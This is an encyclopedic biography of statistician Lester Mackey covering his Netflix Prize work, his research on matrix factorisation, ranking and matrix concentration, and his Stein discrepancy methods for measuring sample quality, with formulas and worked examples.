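# Lester Mackey: career and research from Princeton and Berkeley to Microsoft Research New England

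## Princeton and the Netflix Prize, 2003 to 2009

Lester Mackey is an American computer scientist and statistician at Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He works in statistical machine learning, the study of programs that find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. The field uses statistical methods to judge how far to trust those predictions. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Lester Mackey*, he works mainly on making such analysis faster and more accurate for very large data sets.

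### Early training and undergraduate research

Mackey grew up on Long Island, New York, where Chrysi Notskas, a teacher in his school district, steered him towards two summer programmes. Amstat News' *Lester Mackey* describes the first, the Ross Mathematics Program, as eight intense weeks of number theory in which teenagers teach themselves to write proofs through daily problem sets. A year later, in 2002, he first did independent research at the Research Science Institute, a free programme for high-school students.

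In March 2003 Mackey came sixth in the Intel Science Talent Search, a national competition for high-school seniors, and won a $25,000 scholarship. Intel (2003) listed his project as a proof of Seymour's conjecture for one class of graphs. The conjecture is that in any network of one-way arrows where no two points point at each other, at least one point can reach at least as many new points in exactly two steps as it reaches in one. Mackey's proof covered networks with a highly regular pattern of arrows. The same year he took a second-place award in mathematics at Intel's international science fair.

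When Mackey was a freshman at Princeton, an Intel researcher who knew of him from science fairs invited him to spend the summer of 2004 at the company's Strategic CAD Labs. Everyone in the group had a PhD, and it had never taken an intern. Mackey told the publisher of Science News that he "came away from that experience determined to get a Ph.D." His mentor there knew Maria Klawe, then Princeton's dean of engineering, and suggested that she recruit him.

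Klawe's project was software for people with aphasia, a disorder, often caused by a stroke, that impairs the ability to speak, read, write or understand language. A commercial product called Lingraphica already let users build phrases out of pictures on a laptop, but they tended to practise at home and leave the laptop there. *Participatory Design with Proxies* (Boyd-Graber, Nikolova and colleagues, 2006), which Mackey wrote with seven others, described a system in which the user composes phrases on a desktop computer and carries them on a handheld device, filed by appointment. Since people with aphasia have trouble explaining what they want from a design, the team consulted three speech-language pathologists in their place. Showing the pathologists prototypes produced useful detail about icons and sound, but the team discovered a larger problem only after asking them for stories about their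 working days. Most patients could not use Lingraphica on their own, so the team had to write a simpler version of that too. Seven people with aphasia then tried the finished design for four weeks.

Mackey worked with David Walker, an assistant professor of computer science, on hardware faults, such as a bit that flips inside a processor in the middle of a calculation. In their approach, a programmer attaches types (labels that a checking program can analyze) to assembly language, the low-level code that a processor executes. The programmer can then establish, before running the code, that it will detect such a fault. Mackey lists the resulting paper, *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language*, in his curriculum vitae as a Best Paper Award winner at PLDI, a major conference on programming languages, in 2007.

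The Computing Research Association named him its outstanding male undergraduate of 2007 for his work with Walker, making him the first Princeton student to win the award. In February of that year, he and Alisha Holland shared the Pyne Honor Prize, the university's highest general distinction for an undergraduate. In Princeton University's *Princeton gives highest awards to top students* (2007), Walker said Mackey had "far exceeded what I imagined it possible for any undergraduate to do". Their work was not in machine learning, which Mackey came to through a contest he had entered with two friends a few months earlier.

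### A million dollars for better predictions

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail company, offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Two fellow seniors, David Weiss and David Lin, burst through Mackey's door with the news. The three called themselves Dinosaur Planet, after the last film listed in the test code, according to Tomlinson's *Underdogs in $1 million challenge*. Princeton University's *CS undergrad alumni are strong contenders for NetFlix Prize* (2009) says they started work in a course they took in 2007. The team's own slides, *The Dinosaur Planet Approach to the Netflix Prize* (Lin, Mackey and Weiss, 2008), give October 2006, which is more likely to be right.

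The problem was collaborative filtering, which means predicting what a person will like from many people's past ratings, with no description of the person or the film. Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings, each from one to five stars, that 480,189 users had given to 17,770 films. A full table of users by films would have about 8.5 billion cells, so contestants knew only 1.18% of it. The ratings were also unevenly spread. Feuerverger, He and Khatri noted in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) that almost half the users had rated *Miss Congeniality*, while one film had only three ratings. Five users had each rated more than 10,000 films, and many others had rated fewer than five.

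Netflix scored entries by root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)}\left(\hat r_{ui}-r_{ui}\right)^2}$$

Here *r* is the rating that user *u* gave film *i*, *r* with a hat is the prediction, and *N* is the number of predictions. A lower RMSE is better, and squaring the errors gives large ones more weight. For example, errors of zero, one and two stars average one star but give an RMSE of 1.29. Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of 1.0540. Cinematch scored 0.9514, so a 10% improvement meant lowering the RMSE to 0.8563.

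To evaluate entries, Netflix took each user's most recent ratings, up to nine per user, and split them at random into three sets of about 1.4 million. It released the probe set with its ratings so that teams could test their predictions. The quiz and test sets together formed the "qualifying" data, for which Netflix withheld the ratings. Teams submitted predictions for all the qualifying data, at most once a day, without knowing which items belonged to which set. A public leaderboard showed their quiz scores, but Netflix kept private the test scores that would decide the prize.

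Probe and qualifying scores are therefore not directly comparable. Teams left the probe ratings out of training when using them to test a model, then normally added them back and retrained before submitting. A good blend thus tended to score better on the qualifying data than on the probe set. Cinematch, however, scored worse on the leaderboard (0.9514) than on the probe set (0.9474).

### Matrix factorisation

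The most useful single family of methods was matrix factorisation, which approximates the huge table of ratings by the product of two much smaller ones. The first small table holds a short list of numbers for each user, *p*, and the second a list of equal length for each film, *q*. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up:

$$\hat r_{ui}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{uk}\,q_{ik}$$

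One factor might measure how much action a film contains and how much a user likes action. Nobody assigns these meanings, and Bell, Bennett and colleagues (2009) warned in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* that some factors may mean nothing to a human reader.

To find the numbers, the program starts from a guess and goes through the known ratings one at a time. For each it computes the error *e*, the true rating minus the prediction, and nudges both lists:

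$$p_{uk}\leftarrow p_{uk}+\eta\,(e\,q_{ik}-\lambda\,p_{uk}),\qquad q_{ik}\leftarrow q_{ik}+\eta\,(e\,p_{uk}-\lambda\,q_{ik})$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The penalty λ pulls every number towards zero, so that the program does not read an elaborate taste into a user who has rated four films. (In their slides Lin and colleagues put *e* outside the brackets, which looks like a slip: minimising the penalised error they state gives the form above.)

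If a user has *p* = (1, 1) and a film has *q* = (2, 1), the predicted rating is 1×2 + 1×1 = 3 stars. If the user actually gave 4, the error *e* is 1. With η and λ both set to 0.1, a large step chosen to make the change visible, the user's list becomes (1.19, 1.09) and the film's becomes (2.08, 1.09). The new prediction is 1.19×2.08 + 1.09×1.09, or about 3.66 stars, so one step has removed about two thirds of the error. The step also changes the predictions for this user's ratings of every other film and for every other user's rating of this film, which is how a known rating helps predict the missing ones.

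Feuerverger and colleagues credit Brandyn Webb, a contestant who wrote under the name Simon Funk, with first making the method public during the contest, along with a simple algorithm for it. Mackey's team, Dinosaur Planet, contributed by building many different models and getting them to work together, not by inventing the method. Among the shortcuts the team recommended in its slides was to "blithely ignore the problem of local minima and convergence testing".

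Among the other models, clustering sorts users into groups with similar tastes and predicts from the group's ratings. In its plain form it did worse than Cinematch, but the team clustered the remaining errors and repeated this for 16 rounds, and the score fell from 0.9428 to 0.9187. Nearest-neighbour methods predict from the user's own ratings of similar films. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a neural network with one layer for a user's ratings and a hidden layer for patterns among them. The "conditional" version also uses which films a user rated, including those in the qualifying data whose ratings Netflix had withheld. The choice of what to watch carries some information about taste, and using it lowered the network's score from 0.9104 to 0.9090.

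The table gives the scores from Lin and colleagues' slides; a dash means the slides list no qualifying score. The last four rows are blends.

| Method | Probe RMSE | Qualifying RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Cinematch (Netflix) | 0.9474 | 0.9514 |
| Plain fuzzy clustering, 37 groups | 0.9502 | – |
| Clustering on errors | 0.9187 | – |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.9184 | – |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.9101 | – |
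| Conditional restricted Boltzmann machine | 0.9090 | – |
| Blend of 50 predictors | 0.8861 | – |
| Same, with extra variables | 0.8841 | 0.8777 |
| Same, with random interactions between predictors | 0.8813 | 0.8753 |
| Best of Dinosaur Planet with best of Gravity | 0.8702 | 0.8675 |

The best single model beat Cinematch by about 4% on the probe set. Further tuning produced smaller and smaller gains, and winning the prize required a 10% improvement.

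### Why blending closed the gap

Blending combines the predictions of several models into one. Lin and colleagues explained that if two models make uncorrelated errors of equal variance, averaging their predictions halves the error variance, because one prediction will often be too low when the other is too high. Models trained on the same ratings share some of their errors, so the actual gain is smaller. Blending still gave the largest gain available. Fifty predictors together reached 0.8861 on the probe set, about 6.5% better than Cinematch.

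The team chose the weights by ridge regression, which finds the weighted sum closest to the true probe ratings while penalising large weights, as in the factorisation above. It also added variables that predicted nothing by themselves, such as the date or the number of films a user had rated. These helped a little, and multiplying predictors together helped more, but searching for the useful pairs took about 36 hours, so the team turned to faster versions.

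A fixed weight has an obvious weakness. One model may be the more reliable for users with hundreds of ratings and another for users with six. Sill, Takacs and colleagues (2009), in *Feature-Weighted Linear Stacking*, a paper that Mackey and Lin wrote with Joseph Sill and Gábor Takács, let the weights vary with the circumstances:

$$b(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,g_i(x),\qquad w_i(x)=\sum_j v_{ij}\,f_j(x)$$

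In this formula *x* is a pair of user and film, each *g* is one model's prediction, and each *f* is a "meta-feature", a fact about the pair such as the logarithm of the number of films the user has rated. Suppose a neighbour model's weight is 0.1 plus 0.2 times that logarithm, taken to base 10. The model then gets a weight of 0.3 for a user with 10 ratings and 0.7 for one with 1,000. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

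$$b(x)=\sum_{i,j}v_{ij}\,f_j(x)\,g_i(x)$$

The unknown numbers *v* now appear only as multipliers, so ordinary linear regression can find them all at once. Other teams had been using neural networks or decision trees to exploit the same kind of information, which took far more tuning. A small version of the regression, with 10 models and 26 meta-features, ran in a minute and a half on one processor core.

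Sill and colleagues applied the method to 119 models and 24 meta-features. On the test set, whose scores they learned only after the contest, RMSE fell from 0.863377 with fixed weights to 0.861405. They also tried simply adding the 24 meta-features to the regression as separate inputs. They reported a gain of one basis point (roughly 0.0001 of RMSE) from this, but the gain calculated from their published scores is about twelve. The full method gained 24 basis points on the same probe data.

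It is unclear how useful this work was outside the contest. Sill and colleagues conceded that a business might not find every meta-feature worth using. Bell and colleagues, the rival team from AT&T Labs, had blended 107 sets of predictions in 2007. Writing with Netflix's Jim Bennett, they concluded that a few well-chosen methods produced most of the improvement. But the prize went to the team with the lowest prediction error, so a difference of two thousandths of a star mattered a great deal.

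### From Dinosaur Planet to The Ensemble

Accounts differ on how quickly the Princeton team rose. Lin and colleagues' slides put it in the leaderboard's top 10 in spring 2007, while Tomlinson wrote that it was in the top 50 of more than 2,000 entrants by graduation in June. Both could be true if other teams overtook it in between, but the slides come from the contestants themselves. Mackey spent that summer as a research intern at AT&T Labs, which employed the leading team, BellKor. In early September, Dinosaur Planet held first place for an hour.

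Netflix had promised a 50,000 dollar Progress Prize to the best team at the end of each year in which nobody reached 10%. Late in September 2007 Dinosaur Planet merged with Gravity, a group of Hungarian graduate students that included Takács, and the alliance took first place just before the deadline. Bell and colleagues recalled that two serious rivals had merged and tied BellKor's score. They do not name the rivals, but they must be these two. The merged team's entry had arrived 72 seconds before BellKor's, so it would have won a tie. BellKor had one submission left. It finished 8.43% better than Cinematch, and the alliance came second with 8.38%.

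Teams had the same reason to merge as to blend models, since people who had worked separately for a year were likely to have made different mistakes. By 2009, when Mackey was a doctoral student at Berkeley, he and Lin were working with the Grand Prize Team, a coalition that supplied the 119 models in Sill and colleagues' experiment. The blend of those models was about 9.6% better than Cinematch on the test set, still short of the 10% target. The Grand Prize Team then became half of a larger coalition, The Ensemble. BellKor had also been merging with other teams and was now part of BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which passed 10% on the leaderboard in June. Under the rules, everyone else then had 30 days to respond.

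Both teams submitted their final entries on 26 July 2009, The Ensemble 20 minutes after its rival. The Ensemble led the leaderboard, 0.8553 to 0.8554, but the leaderboard showed only scores on the quiz set, a random half of the data. A lead of 0.0001 there might not carry over to the other half, the test set, which Netflix had kept hidden so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the quiz answers through repeated submissions. On the test set, where the target was 0.8572, both teams scored 0.8567. The rules counted scores to four decimal places, so this was a tie, and ties went to the earlier entry.

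BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos had a slightly lower error than The Ensemble, 0.856704 against 0.856714, according to Feuerverger and colleagues. Amstat News says The Ensemble lost a million dollars by 20 minutes, but comparing the scores to six decimal places would have produced the same winner. Netflix awarded the prize on 21 September 2009.

Mackey has since told students who want to learn machine learning to start with a public competition because it offers real data and a problem somebody cares about.

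## Doctorate at Berkeley and teaching at Stanford, 2007 to 2016

After Princeton, Mackey began a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007. His adviser was Michael I. Jordan, who held posts in computer science and statistics. Mackey earned a master's degree in statistics in 2011 and his PhD in 2012. In his thesis, *Matrix Factorization and Matrix Concentration*, he thanked Jordan for teaching him "to balance theoretical rigor with practical relevance".

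Much of the thesis deals with matrix factorisation, which he had used in the Netflix Prize. One chapter grew out of a late-night conversation in a hotel room with David Weiss, his team-mate from Dinosaur Planet. Ordinary matrix factorisation gives each user one fixed list of tastes. The chapter's model also lets users and films belong to several groups at once, so a user's tastes can shift from one rating to the next. It predicted ratings better than the leading factorisation methods in every experiment, even with fewer parameters. The gains were largest for films with few ratings and much disagreement among users.

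Another chapter corrects a common step in sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis summarises many variables by a few weighted combinations of them. The sparse version allows only a few non-zero weights, so that a biologist, for example, can see which genes matter. Programs usually find one combination, remove its influence from the data and then find the next. The standard removal step works if the combination is an eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, a direction the matrix stretches without turning. Sparse combinations generally are not eigenvectors, so some of their influence can remain. Mackey developed replacements for this step, the most general of which typically did better on real data.

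### Why common ranking methods fail

The Netflix Prize rewarded accurate predictions of ratings, but search engines and recommenders mainly need to put items in the right order. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan asked whether the usual methods for learning a ranking find the best one given plenty of data. The paper won the best student paper award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

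A ranking program gives each item a score and sorts by score. The natural measure of its error is a penalty for every pair in the wrong order. This measure is hard to minimise, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it unchanged and then suddenly makes it jump. Programs therefore minimise a smoother substitute, a surrogate loss. The surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the true error as the data grow:

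$$R_\varphi(f_n)\to R_\varphi^*\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_n)\to R^*$$

Here *f* with subscript *n* is the scoring rule learned from *n* examples, *R* is its expected true error, *R* with subscript φ is its expected surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest achievable value. With an inconsistent surrogate, a program can end up with the wrong order no matter how much data it has.

For yes-or-no classification, statisticians already had a simple test: a convex (bowl-shaped) surrogate is consistent exactly when it slopes downwards at zero. Many ranking methods borrowed such a function φ and applied it to the difference between two items' scores:

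$$\varphi(s,G)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,\phi(s_i-s_j)$$

In this formula, *s* is an item's score, *G* is a set of preferences, and *a* is the strength of the preference for item *i* over item *j*. Duchi and colleagues proved that convex surrogates of this form are inconsistent even in a "low-noise" setting. In that setting, if people on balance prefer A to B and B to C, their net preference for A over C is at least as strong as the other two net preferences combined.

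Suppose half of a site's users prefer film A to B with strength 1, B to C with strength 3, and A to C with strength 10. The other half state only one preference, for C over A, with strength 6. The net preference for A over C is 4, which equals 1 + 3, so this is a low-noise case. The best order is A, B, C, which goes against only the second group and has a penalty of 6. The scores that minimise a standard surrogate, the logistic loss φ(*s*) = log(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), put B 0.60 above A, and A 0.69 above C. This gives the order B, A, C, which has a penalty of 7.

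The logistic loss produces the wrong ranking here because it depends on how far apart the scores are, while the true error depends only on their order. Users disagree about A and C, which keeps those two scores close together. No one disputes that B beats C, so minimizing the loss puts B's score well above C's, and therefore above A's too.

Duchi and colleagues proposed a loss that is linear in the score differences, with an extra term *r* that stops the scores from running off to infinity:

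$$\varphi(s,G)=\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\,(s_j-s_i)+\nu\sum_i r(s_i)$$

The constant ν sets the weight of the extra term. If *r* is the square of the score, each item's best score is proportional to the total strength of the preferences for it minus the total against it. In the example, A gets 1 + 10 − 6 = 5, B gets 3 − 1 = 2 and C gets 6 − 10 − 3 = −7, which puts them in the right order. They proved that this loss is consistent whenever the low-noise condition holds. Without a restriction of this kind, finding the best order is NP-hard, so no surrogate that a computer can minimise efficiently is consistent unless P = NP.

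They tested the linear loss on 100,000 film ratings by 943 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. With 160,000 training pairs, its average penalty on new pairs was 0.461, about 3% lower than the 0.474 for both the logistic loss and the hinge loss, another common choice. With only 20,000 pairs it already reached 0.465, which was better than the other two did with eight times as much data.

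Existing ranking methods had good guarantees when people rated every item, but real users click on one or two search results and ignore the rest. In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012) proposed pooling many people's partial preferences for the same query before training on them. Averaging enough comparisons gives a fairly complete picture of the population's preferences, which a consistent loss can then use. Their method averages the loss over every possible group of *k* judgments. Splitting the data into separate batches of *k* would be simpler, but the result could then depend heavily on the order of the data.

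### Factoring a large matrix in pieces

By 2011 researchers had methods for filling in an incomplete matrix that came with proofs of accuracy, unlike the quick methods of the Netflix Prize. The proven methods were slow because they repeated a demanding calculation, the singular value decomposition, on the whole matrix at every step. *On statistics, computation and scalability* (2013) notes that the computation many factorisation procedures need grows as the cube of the number of rows or columns, so doubling that number multiplies the work by eight.

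Mackey, Jordan and Talwalkar (2011), in *Divide-and-Conquer Matrix Factorization*, proposed a way round this that leaves the slow method itself unchanged. (Ameet Talwalkar was a colleague at Berkeley, and this project too began as a conversation in a hotel.) Their procedure, Divide-Factor-Combine, has three steps:

1. Split the columns of the matrix at random into several groups.
2. Fill in each group separately, on its own processor, with any existing method.
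3. Take the patterns found in one group and rebuild every column as the closest possible mixture of them.

The last step is needed because the program fills in each group separately. In the most accurate version, the program repeats this step with each group's patterns in turn and averages the results.

The procedure relies on a random group of columns containing all the patterns in the whole matrix, which is likely when the information is well spread out. The procedure fails for a matrix that is zero except in one cell, but no method can recover that matrix without seeing that cell. For well-spread matrices, Mackey and colleagues proved that the error is very likely to be at most slightly more than twice the bound for the slow method. However, the procedure may need more known entries than the slow method.

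The table gives results for 10 million MovieLens ratings and the 100 million Netflix ratings, with errors given as root mean squared error (RMSE). The results come from a longer version of the paper, *Distributed Matrix Completion and Robust Factorization* (Mackey, Talwalkar and Jordan, 2011).

| Method | MovieLens error | MovieLens time | Netflix error | Netflix time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow method on whole matrix | 0.8005 | 552 s | 0.8433 | 4,775 s |
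| Ten groups, not combined | 0.8461 | 56 s | 0.8491 | 548 s |
| Ten groups, one set of patterns | 0.8270 | 56 s | 0.8486 | 548 s |
| Ten groups, averaged | 0.8117 | 56 s | 0.8434 | 548 s |
| Four groups, averaged | 0.7944 | 146 s | 0.8411 | 1,275 s |

On the Netflix data, ten groups with averaging matched the slow method's accuracy in about a ninth of the time. Four groups were slightly more accurate than the slow method on both data sets. Most of the improvement from combining groups on Netflix came from averaging, since using a single set of patterns was barely more accurate than leaving the groups uncombined. The Netflix errors are not comparable with the prize-winning 0.8567, though they are lower, because Mackey and colleagues tested on ratings chosen at random, while the contest used each user's most recent ones.

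The parallel running times are also calculated rather than measured. Mackey and colleagues ran the groups one after another on a single processor core, then added the time for the slowest group to the time for splitting and combining. Ten Netflix groups at roughly 548 seconds each would take longer on one core than the original 4,775 seconds, so the saving depends on having ten processors.

The method can save more time when a calculation's running time rises steeply with the size of the problem. Mackey (2015), in a talk titled *Divide-and-Conquer Matrix Factorization*, gave the example of sorting 9,000 YouTube videos by content. Splitting the job into five parts cut the time from a day and a half to an hour, with comparable results.

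In another application, surveillance video, each frame becomes a column of a matrix, the still background is the repeated pattern, and people walking past are treated as large errors to remove. On a 13-second clip of a hall, the calculated time fell from 342.5 seconds to 5.2, fast enough to process the video as it was recorded. The estimated background differed from the slow method's by an RMSE of 1.55 on a 256-level brightness scale. Each group at that setting was a single frame, so this speed would take 200 processors.

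### How far a random matrix can stray

To prove that Divide-Factor-Combine works, Mackey needed to show that a random batch of columns resembles the whole matrix. Such results, called concentration inequalities, limit the chance that a random quantity lands far from its average. For example, the total of 10,000 coin tosses, scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, could be 10,000 but will rarely exceed a few hundred. A matrix concentration inequality limits the chance that a sum of random matrices lands far from its average.

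Mackey, Jordan and colleagues (2012), in *Matrix concentration inequalities via the method of exchangeable pairs*, proved several such results. Joel Tropp, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, was among the co-authors. One result extends a classical inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's to matrices. Let the *Y*s be independent random symmetric matrices with *d* rows and columns, each averaging zero, and let the square of each *Y* never exceed the square of a fixed matrix *A*. Then for any positive *t*

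$$P\Big\{\lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_k Y_k\Big)\ge t\Big\}\le d\,e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \sigma^2=\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k\big(A_k^2+\mathbb{E}\,Y_k^2\big)\Big\|$$

The left side is the chance that the largest eigenvalue of the sum is at least *t*. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its eigenvectors. The double bars also denote a largest eigenvalue here, and 𝔼 denotes an average.

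For example, take 10,000 matrices of size 100 by 100, each with coin-toss values of +1 or −1 down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square of each matrix is the identity matrix, so σ² is 10,000. The largest eigenvalue of the sum could be as high as 10,000, but the chance that it reaches 500 is at most 100 × e<sup>−12.5</sup>, or about 4 in 10,000. The eigenvalues of the sum are 100 separate coin-toss totals, and the factor *d* = 100 accounts for the chance that any one of them is large. The inequality also holds when the matrices are not diagonal and the eigenvalues depend on all the entries together.

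The usual proof for ordinary numbers turns the exponential of a sum into a product of exponentials. This fails for matrices because the order of multiplication matters. Earlier proofs relied on deep theorems about matrices to avoid the problem. Mackey and colleagues instead used a technique from Stein's method, which Mackey later used to judge samples. They pick one matrix in the sum at random and replace it with an independent copy. The old and new sums form an "exchangeable pair", which means that swapping them does not change their joint probabilities. If such a replacement typically changes the sum only a little, the sum is unlikely to be far from its average.

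This approach gave the best possible constant, ½, in the exponent of the Hoeffding inequality, but its constants for Bernstein's inequality were slightly worse than those Tropp had already obtained. More importantly, the approach also covers some sums whose terms depend on one another.

Daniel Paulin pointed out in *A Note on Matrix Concentration Inequalities via the Method of Exchangeable Pairs* (2012) that the first version of the method could not recover a standard bound for quantities that change only slightly when one input changes. He extended the method to cover such quantities, then worked with Mackey and Tropp on a more general theory, published in 2016. Tropp left the technique out of *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) "with some regret" because the ideas seemed less accessible to a broad audience.

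### Stanford and the ALS prize

In September 2012 Mackey moved to Stanford as a Simons Math+X postdoctoral fellow, working with Emmanuel Candès, whose research on incomplete matrices had provided some of the theory behind Divide-Factor-Combine. A year later he became an assistant professor of statistics, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. According to his curriculum vitae, he taught the theory of statistics every autumn from 2013 to 2015, as well as courses on statistical learning and data mining.

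Also in 2012, he and Lilly Fang took first place in a $50,000 contest to predict the progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, or Lou Gehrig's disease), which destroys the nerve cells that control movement. The charity Prize4Life ran the contest using PRO-ACT, a newly released database of patients from past clinical trials. ALS advances much faster in some people than in others, so it can be hard to tell whether a patient in a trial is doing well because of the drug. A good forecast of each patient's decline would make this easier to judge.

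They used Bayesian additive regression trees. A regression tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about a patient, such as whether a test result is above some level. The method adds up the numbers from many small trees, each of which corrects what the others leave unexplained. The Bayesian part assumes at the start that each tree is small and has little influence, so no single tree can fit the quirks of a few patients. It also produces a range of plausible predictions for each patient, which shows how uncertain the forecast is. The MacArthur Foundation says the predictions were more accurate than clinicians' predictions, but does not say by how much. Mackey and Fang co-wrote, with others, a paper on the contest that appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2014.

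At Stanford, Mackey also worked with particle physicists, using deep neural networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. He and Rina Foygel, now Rina Foygel Barber, studied when a program can separate a signal from structured corruption. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics (2023) later reported that both had become MacArthur Fellows in the same year.

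He also created a working group, Statistics for Social Good, and organised it from 2013 until he left in 2016. He spoke about it at Stanford that year and in 2017 at the AI Now Symposium, a meeting on the social effects of AI. On his Microsoft profile he describes it as perhaps "quixotic", but says he hopes to "use computer science and statistics to change the world for the better".

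## Measuring and compressing samples, from Stanford to Microsoft, 2015 to 2026

In September 2016 Mackey left Stanford's faculty for Microsoft Research New England, though he has remained an adjunct professor of statistics at Stanford. According to his curriculum vitae, he became a principal researcher in 2019 and a senior principal researcher in September 2024. The CV, which includes a 2026 award, lists both the senior title and the Stanford post as current. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, March 2026) also gives his affiliation as Microsoft Research. An undated page from Harvard's statistics department lists him as an associate.

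Mackey told the publisher of Science News that the lab is "very much like a university". Its researchers choose their own problems and publish everything. The main difference, he said, is that they can spend all their time on research, or teach at a neighbouring university if they prefer. He also found his colleagues more hands-on. Computer scientists there share a floor with economists, anthropologists and communication scholars, and he said this led him to problems he had not considered.

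His best-known theoretical work from these years began at Stanford in 2015 with the question of how to tell a good sample from a bad one.

### A sample in place of a distribution

Statisticians often need averages over a probability distribution that they can only partly write down. In Bayesian statistics, for example, the probability of a set of parameter values is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the data. To make the total probability equal one, statisticians must divide this product by its integral over all possible parameter values, which they usually can't compute.

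The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. The points it visits form a sample that represents the target distribution. An exact walk can be slow because each step may require a pass through all the data. Faster versions use only part of the data at each step, but they settle on a slightly wrong distribution. They can still be worthwhile if the extra points they produce reduce random error by more than the shortcut adds in bias.

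The usual checks do not show the bias. Effective sample size, for instance, estimates how many independent draws a sample is worth, but it assumes that the walk converges to the right distribution. In *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015), Mackey and Jackson Gorham, who was also in Stanford's statistics department, looked for a score that did not rely on this assumption. The score had to be computable, go to zero when a sample converged to its target, and stay above zero when it did not.

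Gorham and Mackey compared the sample's averages with the target's for many functions and measured the largest gap. Because the target's averages generally can't be computed, they used only functions whose average under the target is known to be zero. They built these functions with a technique that Charles Stein had introduced to measure how close a sum of random quantities comes to a normal distribution. Mackey had already used a different part of Stein's method in his work on random matrices.

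### The Stein discrepancy

Let *p* be the target density and *g* a smooth function that assigns a vector to each point. The Langevin Stein operator *T* turns *g* into an ordinary function:

$$(Tg)(x)=\nabla\cdot g(x)+g(x)\cdot\nabla\log p(x)$$

In one dimension, *Tg* is *g*′(*x*) + *g*(*x*) (log *p*)′(*x*). Multiplying it by *p*(*x*) gives the derivative of *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*). The integral of that derivative over the whole line is the difference between the values of *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*) at the two ends, which is zero if *p*(*x*)*g*(*x*) goes to zero at both ends. So *Tg* averages zero under the target for every such *g*.

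The unknown constant also disappears. Suppose *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*Z*, where *q* is the part one can write down and *Z* is the constant. Then log *p* = log *q* − log *Z*, and the derivative of log *Z* is zero.

For a standard normal target, log *p* is −*x*²/2 plus a constant, so

$$(Tg)(x)=g'(x)-x\,g(x)$$

Taking *g*(*x*) = *x* gives 1 − *x*², which averages zero under the target because a standard normal has variance 1. On the sample {−2, 2} it averages −3, which shows that the sample is too spread out. But it also averages zero on {−1, 1}, even though two points represent a normal distribution poorly, so one function is not enough. Taking *g*(*x*) = *x*³ gives 3*x*² − *x*⁴, which averages 2 on {−1, 1} instead of zero.

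The Stein discrepancy is the worst result over a whole set 𝒢 of such functions:

$$S=\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (Tg)(x_i)\right|$$

The set must limit the size of *g*, since doubling *g* doubles the result. Gorham and Mackey capped *g*, its slope and how fast its slope changes. They showed that these limits need to be imposed only at the sample points and between selected pairs of them, rather than at infinitely many points. The calculation then becomes a set of linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with one for each dimension.

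They proved that if the target has a single, well-rounded peak, the score goes to zero only when the samples converge to the target. *Measuring Sample Quality with Diffusions* (Gorham, Duncan and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to targets with several peaks or heavy tails.

### Replacing linear programs with a formula

In 2016 two other groups, one of which included Mackey's former adviser Michael Jordan, found a choice of 𝒢 that needs no linear programs. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that scores the similarity of two points. Writing *s* for the derivative of log *p*, the one-dimensional version is

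$$\text{KSD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k_p(x_i,x_j)$$

$$k_p(x,y)=s(x)s(y)\,k+s(x)\,\partial_y k+s(y)\,\partial_x k+\partial_x\partial_y k$$

A computer can work on many pairs of points at once when calculating the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD). In *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, Gorham and Mackey (2017) found that this calculation was 10 to 1,000 times faster in four dimensions than solving the linear programs.

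Their main contribution was a warning about the choice of kernel. They proved that from three dimensions up, the popular Gaussian kernel can give scores that shrink to zero for samples that never converge, even when the target is a normal distribution. To build such a sample, they scattered *n* points over a ball that grows with *n*, keeping the points far apart. The Gaussian kernel falls off so fast that the terms for pairs of different points practically vanish. What remains is each point's own term, which is roughly its squared distance from the centre. In *d* dimensions these terms add at most about

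$$4\,n^{2/d-1}(\log n)^2$$

to the squared score. This goes to zero once *d* is at least 3, although the points are drifting off to infinity.

Gorham and Mackey's remedy was a kernel that falls off slowly, the inverse multiquadric:

$$k(x,y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\|x-y\|^2}}$$

At a distance of 10, this kernel is still about 0.1, while the Gaussian kernel is about 10<sup>−22</sup>. They proved that with the more slowly decaying kernel, the score goes to zero only if the sample converges to the target, for a broad class of targets that includes many standard regression models. In the example above, {−1, 1} scores 0.73 and {−2, 2} scores 1.37.

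The choice of kernel also matters in practice. In one experiment, they drew 500 points from a normal distribution, added a random number between 0 and 1 to the first coordinate of each, and tested whether the points still looked normal. In 25 dimensions, the test with the new kernel detected the change in all 400 simulations. With the Gaussian kernel, it detected the change 2% of the time, compared with 26% for a standard normality test.

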